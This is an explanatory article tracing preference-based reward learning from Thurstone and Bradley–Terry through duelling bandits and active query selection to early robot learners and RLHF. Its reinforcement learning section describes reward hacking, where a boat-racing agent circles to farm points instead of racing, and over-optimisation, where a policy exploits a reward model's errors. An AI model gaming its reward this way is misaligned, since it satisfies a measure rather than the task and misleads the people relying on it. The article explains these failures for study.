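# Learning reward functions from human comparisons, from early robotics and bandit research to ChatGPT

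## How can a machine learn a goal from comparisons?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine using people's judgments of its behaviour. It suits tasks where nobody can write the goal down as a formula. A person looks at two pieces of behaviour, such as two clips of a simulated robot or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A program then uses many of these choices to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to whatever the machine does. Training adjusts the machine to make this number as large as possible.

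The method became widely known through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, but its parts are much older. Psychologists were turning comparisons into scores in the 1920s. By 2011 two research groups had independently proposed reinforcement learning from comparisons, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). It was then usually called preference-based reinforcement learning, a name that still overlaps with the newer one, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many researchers cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) as the founding work of RLHF, though that paper used the older term.

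### Reinforcement learning and its reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, acts in an environment, which may be a game, a physics simulator or a real room. At each step the environment is in some state (for a robot, the position and speed of every joint). The agent takes an action, such as a push on one joint, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses each action using a rule called its policy, which usually assigns a probability to every possible action instead of selecting a single one. The sequence of states and actions in a run is called a trajectory, and a short piece of a trajectory is called a segment.

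After each action the agent also receives a reward, which is a single number. The learning algorithm tries out actions and shifts the policy towards those that lead to a larger total reward over the trajectory. Many versions give later rewards less weight by multiplying them by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1.

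The reward is the algorithm's only information about the task, so anything the designer leaves out of it plays no part in training. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a simple example from a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's researchers used those points as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with good racing. The trained agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to the moment they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

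The learning algorithm worked correctly here. It maximised its reward, but the reward was a poor measure of how well it raced. Researchers call this reward hacking. In a racing game, a programmer could probably fix the problem by rewarding progress around the course, but other tasks have no such obvious fix. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be computed from the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear how to do that, even though people can tell a clean table from a dirty one at a glance.

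### Demonstrations, scores and comparisons

One way to use that human knowledge is to record a person doing the task. An agent can copy the recorded actions, which is imitation learning, or a program can infer a reward function that would explain the behaviour and train a policy on it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined inverse reinforcement learning, the second approach, as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used driving as an example. A good driver can trade off several things at once but would struggle to write down their exact weights. The paper's algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and tries to recover the weights from the expert's driving.

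To teach a machine by demonstration, a person must be able to perform the task well, which rules out robots with many joints and bodies quite unlike ours. Demonstrations are also ambiguous, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal and so is consistent with any demonstration. An algorithm needs further assumptions to exclude such answers. Kaufmann and colleagues add that the learner has trouble outperforming its teacher, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

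A person can instead watch the agent and score its behaviour. In Knox and Stone's *TAMER* (2008), human trainers watched a program play Tetris and sent it numerical rewards. The program fitted a model of the trainer's rewards and chose the moves with the highest predicted reward. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it reached that level about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. The trainer doesn't need to be good at Tetris, but the scores mean little unless the same person would give the same behaviour the same score an hour later. Trainers tend to judge an agent against its recent behaviour, so their scores drift as it improves.

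A person comparing two clips judges them against each other, so they don't need a scoring scale and only have to recognise the better behaviour. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people compared clips much more consistently than they gave absolute scores, especially on simulated robots.

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, while a mark out of ten could in principle carry more than three. The choice also covers whole clips and does not show which moment decided it. With few labels, the fitted reward may depend on an irrelevant feature that the better clips happen to share, a risk that Kaufmann and colleagues discuss. The two clips also have to be comparable. It is hard to judge a robot that starts upright against one that starts on its back.

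### The Bradley–Terry model

People also contradict themselves, sometimes giving different answers when they see the same pair twice. A rule that always places the winner above the loser can't fit both answers. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure differences in quality. He supposed that each look at an object, such as a specimen of handwriting, produces an impression of its quality, and that these impressions fluctuate around a typical value. An observer who compares two specimens picks the one that gives the higher impression at that moment. The closer the specimens are in quality, the more often the fluctuations reverse their order and the more evenly the choices split, so the proportion of choices measures the distance between them. In Thurstone's simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate independently and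 equally, a 73 percent preference puts two specimens 0.87 standard deviations apart.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model closely related to this one in 1952. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traces his interest to taste testing, which has no natural measuring scale and in which tasters tire if they judge too many samples at once. Bradley and Terry gave every item a positive number, its worth, and set the probability that a taster picks an item from a pair equal to that item's share of the pair's total worth. An item of worth 3 is picked over an item of worth 1 three times in four. Both Bradley and Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, point out that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model in 1929 to rank chess players.

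Work on reward learning uses the logarithm of the worth, which can be any number, positive or negative. Write r_A and r_B for these scores. The model then becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above the other score. Thurstone's version uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, and Bradley reports that the two give very similar results in practice.

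When people compare clips of behaviour, r_A is the sum of the rewards over all the steps of clip A. Suppose a reward function gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, and the three steps of clip B rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The sums are 2 and 1, a difference of 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent of the time.

Fitting runs this calculation in reverse. A program starts from the recorded choices and looks for the rewards that make them most probable. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person picked. If the person picked A, the loss is −ln(0.73), or 0.31. If the person picked B, it is −ln(0.27), or 1.31. The program adds up the losses over all the comparisons and adjusts the reward function a little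 at a time to reduce the total. Choices that the model considered less probable have a larger effect on the adjustment. In this example, a choice of B pushes the two sums together nearly three times as strongly as a choice of A pushes them apart.

The fitted model can estimate the result of a comparison that nobody made. In one of Bradley's data sets, tasters made 372 comparisons among four versions of a product, but never compared the third version with the fourth. The fitted worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14, so the model gives the third version a 62 percent chance of beating the fourth, based only on how each did against the other two. A reward model, meaning a reward function learned from human judgments, can also score behaviour that no person has ever seen, because it computes the reward from what is in the clip, usually with a neural network, instead of storing one number per item.

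The prediction depends only on the difference between the two sums of rewards, so no number of comparisons can reveal the sums themselves. Adding 10 to both sums in the example makes them 12 and 11, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.73. Thurstone had already noted that the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Often this does no harm. If every trajectory has the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step raises all the totals equally and doesn't change the best policy. The constant matters when the agent can end a run early. If the agent loses a point at every step, the best policy may be to quit at once, whereas if it gains a point at every step, the best policy may be to prolong the run. Christiano and colleagues set the constant by shifting the learned rewards so that they averaged zero.

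Doubling the sums to 4 and 2, however, raises the prediction from 0.73 to 0.88, so the size of the gap represents how reliably people choose one option over the other. If people always choose A, a larger gap always fits the data better, and the scores grow without limit. More generally, Newman states that a best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. The usual remedy is to add a term to the fit that keeps the scores moderate.

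Bradley found that the formula usually fitted data from food and consumer testing, and that when it failed, one of the items often had some characteristic that the others lacked. This is encouraging, but comparing foods is very different from judging how a robot walks. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes when one option is much better than the other, whereas a bored or distracted person will sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that one answer in ten was random.

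Pooling the answers of several people is riskier. Thurstone thought it safe to treat a group like a single observer provided that the group was not split by prejudices for or against some element of the specimens. An example from Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper shows what a split can do. Two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge saw every pair five times. These are the fitted worths:

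| Diet | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The first diet comes last in the pooled column, although it was the second judge's favourite by a wide margin. The pooled numbers are also so close that a statistical test shows no clear preference among the diets, which hides the main finding that the judges disagreed. A single reward model fitted to many people's choices averages over their disagreements in the same way.

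### The loop

The method has three parts. First, the current policy acts, and a program takes pairs of segments from its trajectories and shows them to a person, who chooses the one they prefer in each pair. Second, another program fits the reward model to all the choices so far by minimising the loss above. Third, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, using the reward model to supply the reward at every step. The improved policy then produces new segments to compare, and the cycle repeats. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, the three parts run at the same time, so the agent does not have to wait for the person.

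A reward model is useful because a reinforcement learning algorithm may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than a person could watch and reward directly. Researchers fit the model to human judgments of a small sample of that experience, and it then scores the rest automatically.

The policy therefore trains on an estimate of the reward, which is good only near the behaviour that people have judged. As the policy improves, it reaches states that appeared in none of the earlier clips, where the reward model's estimates may be badly wrong. If they are too high, the training algorithm will steer the policy towards those states, much as it steered the boat into the lagoon. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the reward model's score keeps rising while people find the behaviour worse. The natural defence is to keep collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour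 and updating the reward model with them. However, the reward then changes while the policy is learning from it, and not every reinforcement learning algorithm works well under those conditions.

### Writing as acting

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text, adjusting the network to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The pretrained model is good at continuing text, but its continuations are not necessarily helpful. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since web pages contain both. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a much smaller collection of example answers that people wrote or chose. This is a form of learning from demonstrations, so somebody has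 to be able to produce a good answer.

To get from there to reinforcement learning, one treats the model as a policy and each word as an action.

| Term | Walking robot | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State | Positions and speeds of the joints | The question and the answer so far |
| Action | A push on the joints | The next word |
| Policy | Rule for choosing the push | The model's probabilities for the next word |
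| Trajectory | One run | One complete answer |
| Reward | A number at each step | Usually one number for the finished answer |

Here the environment does little more than append each word to the text. The language model writes an answer by drawing one word at a time from its own probabilities, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm makes the words of high-scoring answers more probable and those of low-scoring answers less so. Developers commonly fit the reward model first and then train the language model against it, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes.

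Comparisons are useful for text because so much of it has no correct answer to check against. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both results. Neither poem is correct or incorrect, yet most readers could say which they like better, even if they could not have written either. The free constant is a slightly bigger problem here. Judges normally compare two answers to the same question, never a poem with an algebra solution, so the comparisons leave a separate constant open for every question. A score of 2 for the poem and 1 for the algebra is therefore no evidence that the poem is better.

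## What did bandit and interactive optimisation research establish about learning from comparisons?

Every comparison takes a person's time, so it matters how many a learner needs and which pairs it shows. In the late 2000s researchers studied both questions in search engines, image design and product recommendation. These settings are simpler than robotics because the learner only has to find a good option, and its choice in one round does not affect the options it faces in the next.

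### Duelling bandits

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options whose values it does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. A gambler plays one of several machines each round, and sees only what that machine pays. The machines have different average payouts. Trying an unfamiliar machine gives the gambler information, but usually earns less than staying with the best one found so far. Regret is how much more the gambler would have earned by playing the best machine in every round.

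A search engine has no direct measure of how good its results are. It could count clicks, but people tend to click on results near the top of the page whether or not they are relevant. In 2008 Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Thorsten Joachims showed that clicks are more reliable for comparing two ranking functions, the formulas that put results in order, than for scoring one on its own. Their technique, interleaving, mixes the results of both functions into one list. In one version, the two functions take turns adding their best remaining result, so position on the page favours neither. The function whose results attract more clicks wins.

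Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, turned learning from comparisons into a new kind of bandit problem. In each round the learner picks two options and sees only which one won. Because there are no payouts, Yue and Joachims define regret using win probabilities. For each chosen option, they take the probability that the best option would beat it and subtract one half. The regret for the round is the sum of the two results. If the best option would beat one choice 70 percent of the time and the other 60 percent of the time, the regret is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Comparing the best option with itself gives zero regret, so a learner that has found the best option can avoid further regret by picking it for both choices.

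### Learning a ranking from clicks

A simple ranking function gives each document a score, which is a weighted sum of features such as how often the search words appear in it. Improving the function means finding better weights. The algorithm that Yue and Joachims proposed does the following for each query:

1. It adds a step in a random direction to the current weights, which gives a rival set of weights.
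2. It ranks the documents with both sets and interleaves the two lists.
3. It uses the clicks to decide which set won.
4. If the rival won, it moves the current weights a little way in the same direction. Otherwise it leaves them alone.

One user's clicks are weak evidence, but the errors cancel over many queries. Suppose the rival wins 55 percent of the time when the step goes one way and 45 percent when it goes the opposite way. If the algorithm tries each way 100 times, it makes about 55 moves forward and 45 back. Yue and Joachims proved that the average move points in the direction in which the probability of winning rises fastest, apart from some blurring caused by the length of the test step. In their tests on artificial problems, the algorithm did about as well as a similar one that was given the exact probability of winning.

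They also proved a limit on the expected regret after T queries:

expected regret ≤ 2λ · T^(3/4) · √(26·R·d·L)

Here d is the number of weights, R is the radius of the region they may lie in, and L limits how sharply the probability of winning can change as the weights change. The factor λ approaches 1 as T grows. The limit on total regret grows more slowly than the number of queries, so the average regret per query falls towards zero. It falls slowly, because halving the limit on the average takes 16 times as many queries.

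The proof assumes that every set of weights has a hidden value, which changes smoothly and has a single peak, and that the probability of winning depends only on the difference between two values, through an S-shaped curve such as the one in the Bradley–Terry model. Real rankings break the smoothness assumption, because quality jumps whenever two documents swap places. Yue and Joachims therefore tested the algorithm on Microsoft search data with 367 features per document, using simulated users who preferred the better ranking more often than not. After ten million comparisons, it scored about 0.60 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.61 for a standard method that used relevance grades for individual documents.

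A large search engine could collect ten million comparisons from its ordinary traffic, but nobody could pay people to make that many judgments of a robot. The algorithm needs so many partly because it uses each comparison for a single step and then discards it. A reward model needs fewer because it is fitted to all the earlier comparisons again each time.

### A short list of options, and cycles

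Sometimes the learner only has to choose from a short list. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues give the example of a search system for a company's internal network, which comes with K ready-made ranking functions and must find the best one for a new customer. Their algorithm picks a candidate at random and repeatedly compares it with each of the other options in turn. It drops an option when the results show with enough confidence that it is worse than the candidate. When the results show with the same confidence that an option is better, that option becomes the new candidate, and the algorithm drops every option that was losing to the old one.

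The expected regret of this method grows in proportion to (K/ε) · log T. Here ε is the best option's margin over the runner-up, which is 0.1 if the best option wins 60 percent of their duels. Yue and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the hardest cases. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of duels needed to tell the two options apart, but each duel adds only half as much regret, so the regret doubles. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of T, going from a million rounds to a trillion only doubles it.

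A knockout tournament would also find the best option, but it might take many more duels. When two poor options are almost equally bad, it may take a huge number of duels to find out which is worse, and each duel gives users poor results. It is better to drop both without finding out.

These results assume that the options can be ranked from best to worst, with the better of any two winning more than half of their duels. Yue and colleagues also restrict how the win rates relate to each other. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, then A must beat C between 70 and 80 percent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model meets these conditions and predicts 78 percent in this example.

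A group of people can easily break them, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Suppose that a search engine's users fall into three groups of equal size, with these preferences among three ranking functions:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A wins two thirds of those duels. Groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. Every option loses to another one, so there is no best option against which to measure regret. A learner that always switches to the winner would cycle from A to C to B and back to A forever. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of the three duels would give all three options the same score and predict an even split in every duel. More data would not help, because the answers contain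 no errors to average out.

### Choosing which pair to show

An artist choosing the look of a surface will answer far fewer questions than a search engine's users. Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh worked on this problem in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007). Graphics software calculates how a material reflects light from parameters that interact in confusing ways, so an artist may recognise the right look immediately but spend a long time adjusting sliders to get it. With their program, the artist instead looks at two images and picks the one closer to what they have in mind.

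After each answer, the program fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the value of every parameter setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. The model assumes that similar settings have similar values, so an answer about one image also improves the estimates for similar images. Brochu and colleagues used Thurstone's model of fluctuating impressions to connect values with choices.

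The program then looks for the setting with the highest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a new image would beat the best one so far, counting zero whenever it falls short. Suppose the best image so far has an estimated value of 5. A new image with an estimate of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has an expected improvement of about 0.20, while one with an estimate of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 has an expected improvement of about 0.40. The program shows the second image, although it is probably worse than the current best, because its value is uncertain enough that it has a fair chance of being much better.

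A more common approach at the time was to learn the whole function accurately by asking about whatever the model was most uncertain of. Brochu and colleagues argued that this wastes questions on settings the artist would never want. They tested the idea on five people, who had to find a target image among 38 materials by repeatedly picking the image that looked more like it. Neither the participants nor the experimenter knew which method was choosing the images.

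| How the program chose the new image | Average clicks to find the target |
| --- | --- |
| Expected improvement | 8.6 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 17.9 |
| Random, spread evenly over the settings | 18.4 |

The study was small, and people were matching a visible target instead of following their own taste. Still, it is good evidence that the choice of question matters, since asking where uncertainty was greatest was hardly better than asking at random. In simulations with two or four parameters, the method found good settings within 50 questions, but with six it did not get close to the best one, and a neural network policy may have thousands.

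### Expected utility of selection

In a related problem, a shopping site has to show products that the customer will like while also learning from what the customer picks. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that these aims do not conflict under fairly general conditions, even though a pair of safe recommendations might seem to reveal little.

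The system starts with a belief about the customer, which is a probability for each utility function (a rule that gives every product a value) that the customer might have. The expected utility of selection is the value that the customer can expect from the product they pick out of the set on display. For two products it is:

P(A picked) × (expected value of A, given that A was picked) + P(B picked) × (expected value of B, given that B was picked)

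The conditions matter because a customer who picks A is more likely to value A. *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives an example with four laptops. The customer is equally likely to be a video editor, who cares only about speed, or a traveller, who cares only about battery life.

| Laptop | Value to the editor | Value to the traveller | Average |
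| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |

If the site could show only one laptop, it should show laptop 2 or laptop 3. But the best pair is laptops 1 and 4, which gives an expected utility of selection of 1.0 because each type of customer finds an ideal laptop. Showing laptops 2 and 3 gives only 0.6, because each type picks a laptop worth 0.6 to them.

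A pair can also serve as a question, after which the site makes one final recommendation. Laptops 2 and 3 make a good question because an editor picks 2 and a traveller picks 3, so the site learns which laptop to recommend. The proof takes any question and replaces each option with the product the site would recommend if the customer picked that option. Here, laptop 2 becomes laptop 1, and laptop 3 becomes laptop 4. The new set, used as a recommendation, is worth at least as much as the old set used as a question. So no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set, which is therefore also a best question.

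In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) reported that finding the best question directly among 506 products took two weeks, while a search that repeated the replacement step took 0.05 seconds. However, the theorem covers only the next question, so it does not show that a series of questions chosen this way is the best possible.

The result also assumes that customers never pick the wrong product. If they pick each inferior option with a small fixed probability, the result still holds as long as the site may show fewer products than the maximum. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it holds approximately. The loss from mistakes is limited because people seldom choose wrongly when the options differ greatly in value, and they lose little if they do so when the values are close. Viappiani and Boutilier showed that the expected loss with two options is never more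 than 0.28, on a scale where a difference of 1 leads people to choose correctly 73 percent of the time.

### From options to behaviour

Reinforcement learning researchers adopted active query selection, which means choosing questions carefully. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) drew on both the image-design and the recommendation work to decide which behaviour to show a person next. Researchers also adopted the models of human error, although the main ones were older than bandit research.

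Bandits have no states, however. A search engine can display any ranking directly, but a robot has to find actions that produce a good walk, and each action changes the situation in which it takes the next. Treating every possible policy as a separate option in a duelling bandit would make the list of options far too long. A toy world with 20 states and 4 actions already has about a trillion policies that assign one action to each state, and the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of options.

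The other missing piece is credit assignment, which means working out which moments in a long behaviour led to the preference. The Bradley–Terry model for clips adds up the rewards of all the steps, so if two clips differ in only one step, comparing them gives information about that step alone. Most clips differ in many steps, so the learner needs many overlapping comparisons to separate their effects.

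*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for settings where both the reward function and the way actions change the state are unknown. The algorithm starts with a probability distribution over both unknowns, based on an existing set of comparisons made by an imperfect judge. In each round it draws two samples from this distribution, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies and receives one preference between the two complete trajectories. It then updates the distribution using that preference and the observed state changes.

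Agnihotri and colleagues measure simple regret, which is how far the final policy falls short of the best one, ignoring poor behaviour during learning. Their upper bound on this regret is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. Better initial comparisons also lower it. But the proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The bound also grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, so it is of little use for a robot whose joints can take any position. For practical use, they developed an approximate version of their method, which outperformed existing methods on simulation and image generation benchmarks.

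## How did the first preference-based robot learners work?

Swarm robotics gave researchers a practical reason to learn from comparisons. A swarm is a large group of small, cheap robots that work together, for example to explore a building. An engineer knows what the whole swarm should achieve but has no good way to work out what each robot should do, so nobody can write a reward function for one robot. Nobody can demonstrate the behaviour either, because a person cannot take the place of a robot that senses the world through a few infrared beams. Simulators help less than usual, because cheap robots differ from one another and the computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the swarm's size. But an expert can still watch two attempts and tell which went better.

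In 2011, *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, described a way to train a robot using an expert's judgment of its behaviour. The robot shows the expert a run, the expert ranks it against earlier ones, and a program fits a scoring function to the rankings. The robot then practises alone, guided by the scoring function, until it has a new policy to show.

### Describing a run by its sensor readings

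The policy was a small neural network with 121 weights that turned readings from eight infrared sensors into commands for two motors. Learning directly which weights the expert likes works badly, because a tiny change to one weight may make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and so change the rest of the run. The expert reacts to what the robot does, so the scoring function needs a description of behaviour.

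Akrour and colleagues took this description from the robot's own log. At each time step, a program compares the current sensor and motor values with a list of earlier readings. If the values are close to one on the list, the step is added to that reading's cluster. If not, the values start a new cluster. The program then describes a run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster, so a run with 70 percent of its time in cluster 1 and 30 percent in cluster 2 becomes (0.7, 0.3). One cluster might correspond to pushing against a wall and another to moving freely, but nobody has to label them. The description does not record the order of events.

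A ranking support vector machine then finds a weight for each cluster. The score of a run is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by the cluster's weight. The fit chooses the weights that minimise

½ × (sum of the squared weights) + C × (total shortfall)

The preferred run in each comparison should score at least 1 more than the other, and the shortfall is how far its lead falls below 1. The number C sets how heavily a shortfall is penalized.

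Suppose the expert prefers a run that spent 40% of its time in cluster 1 and 60% in cluster 2, u2 = (0.4, 0.6), to one that spent 70% and 30%, u1 = (0.7, 0.3). If C is large, u2 must score at least 1 higher than u1, and the smallest weights that achieve this are about −1.67 and 1.67. With these weights, u1 scores −0.67 and u2 scores 0.33. A new run of (0.2, 0.8) scores 1.0, so it ranks above both, although the expert has never seen it.

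Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, this fit involves no probabilities. Once the two scores are 1 apart, the comparison has no further effect on the weights. But the result is still effectively a reward function, because each step of a run receives the weight of the cluster it visits, and the run's score is the average of those weights.

To practise, the robot tries seven random variations of its best policy, keeps the one with the highest score and repeats. In one test it did this ten times between questions, so it made 70 practice runs for every run the expert judged. A cluster that no ranked run has visited has a weight of zero, so the score alone does not reward the robot for trying anything new. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for policies that visited different clusters from those visited by earlier policies.

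That test used a maze in which the robot's short-range sensors gave similar readings in most places. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the expert had to judge every candidate policy. Fitting the score to the network's weights instead of the clusters did not reduce the number of demonstrations. In another test, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and the scoring function cut the number of judgments about tenfold.

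Both tests ran in a simulator with a program playing the expert, although the method was meant to work without a simulator. The results are good evidence that a fitted score can replace most of the expert's judging when the answers are consistent, but they don't show that an engineer watching a real swarm would answer consistently.

### Choosing the next run to show

The bonus for novelty was a rule of thumb. In APRIL, their 2012 program, Akrour and colleagues replaced it with an approximation to the expected utility of selection, the value that the expert can expect from whichever run they prefer. An exact calculation would average over every set of weights that agrees with the expert's past answers, which is impractical with hundreds of clusters. APRIL considers just one set of weights for each answer the expert might give:

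1. It adds "the candidate wins" to the recorded comparisons, fits the weights again and computes the candidate's score.
2. It adds "the current best run wins" instead, fits the weights again and computes the current best run's score.
3. It divides each score by the minimum that the fit reached, and adds the two results.

The division is used in place of a probability. If an answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, the minimum is large and that answer gets little weight.

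We can show the effect by extending the example above, with u2 as the current best run and C = 100, the value used in APRIL. Candidate A is the run (0.2, 0.8) again. Candidate B spends half its time in a third cluster that no earlier run has visited.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares of time | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
| Score with the current weights | 1.0 | 0.17 |
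| If the candidate wins | 1.50 / 6.25 = 0.24 | 0.56 / 4.59 = 0.12 |
| If u2 wins | 0.33 / 169 = 0.00 | 0.89 / 3.70 = 0.24 |
| Total | 0.24 | 0.36 |

APRIL would show the expert B, although A scores far higher under the current weights. A only goes further in a direction the expert already liked, so under a linear score the expert couldn't prefer u2 to A without contradicting the earlier answer, and asking would add little information. The expert could answer either way about B, and both answers would give the new cluster a weight.

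Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL against inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems, averaging the results over 101 runs. In the mountain car problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The simulated expert preferred the attempt that reached the top sooner or, if neither did, the one that came closer. In the cancer treatment problem, the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year. A larger dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic, and the simulated expert preferred the treatment that ended with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity.

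Inverse reinforcement learning started with a complete expert demonstration and found the best policy after about seven rounds on the car problem and two on the cancer problem. APRIL had no demonstration but caught up on both after about 15 rankings, each a one-bit answer. A general-purpose optimisation method did not catch up on either in the time allowed. Both tests were simple, though, since two numbers describe the whole state in each problem and the simulated expert always applied the same criterion.

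### Short segments and a target policy

APRIL's expert had to watch complete runs, which could last 1,000 steps on the mountain car task. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli's *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* proposed showing the expert two short segments that start from the same state. Most segments were about ten steps long, but those for a simulated bicycle were 300 steps, which is only a few seconds of riding.

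Their method uses a target policy instead of a reward function. It assumes that the expert has this policy in mind and prefers whichever segment looks more like what the policy would have done. To test a possible target policy, the program runs it from the same starting state and adds up, step by step, how far its states and actions are from those in each segment. It then converts the difference between the two totals into a probability for each answer, using the same normal curve as Thurstone. If one segment is closer to the target by 1 unit, the model predicts that the expert will choose it 84 percent of the time.

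The program starts with a probability distribution over policies. Each answer makes the policies that predicted it more probable and the others less so. No simple formula describes the resulting distribution, so the program draws a large sample of policies from it. At the end, it keeps the most probable one.

Wilson and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the questions. In query by disagreement, the program draws two policies from the current distribution and shows their segments if the segments differ enough. A slower method, expected belief change, generates many possible pairs and picks the one whose answer should shift the distribution most. On the mountain car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random pairs often showed almost the same behaviour twice. But 25 random questions were enough on the acrobot, a two-link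 robot that swings itself up into a handstand, and random questions also did well on the bicycle. Careful selection therefore helps in tasks where informative pairs are rare.

The answers again came from a program, which held a hand-designed target policy and compared segments using the same distance formula that the learner assumed, plus some random error. The tests therefore show that the method finds the target when its model of the expert is correct. A real person might prefer a segment for a reason that the distance formula doesn't include. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, also point out that a sensible distance is hard to define when the state has many dimensions.

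Short segments also require useful starting states. From most positions of the bicycle, no policy can prevent a fall, so all segments look equally bad. Wilson and colleagues avoided this by starting the bicycle close to balance, but choosing such states requires some knowledge of the task.

### Allowing for the user's mistakes

Users are most likely to make mistakes when comparing runs of similar quality. They see many such pairs early in training, when all the runs are bad, and again near the end, when all the runs are good. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) built a model of these errors into their learner. They assumed that the user always answers correctly when two runs differ in score by more than some threshold, and that below it the chance of a correct answer falls steadily as the difference shrinks, reaching one half when the scores are equal.

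The program does not know the threshold, so it averages over all values from zero to a maximum M. If z is the score of A minus the score of B, and lies between −M and M, the result is

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + (z / 2M) × (1 + ln(M / |z|))

With M = 1, a set of weights that puts A ahead by 0.25 predicts that the user will choose A about 80 percent of the time, while a set that puts A behind by 0.25 predicts 20 percent. If the user chooses A, the first set's probability relative to the second quadruples, but the second remains possible, so a single careless answer can no longer eliminate the correct weights.

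In a small simulated grid world, Akrour and colleagues varied both the reliability of the simulated user and the reliability that the program assumed. When the program assumed a less reliable user, the user made more mistakes, even though the user's actual reliability setting had not changed. A program that gives little weight to each answer learns slowly, so it keeps showing the user poor runs, which are hard to tell apart, and gets more wrong answers.

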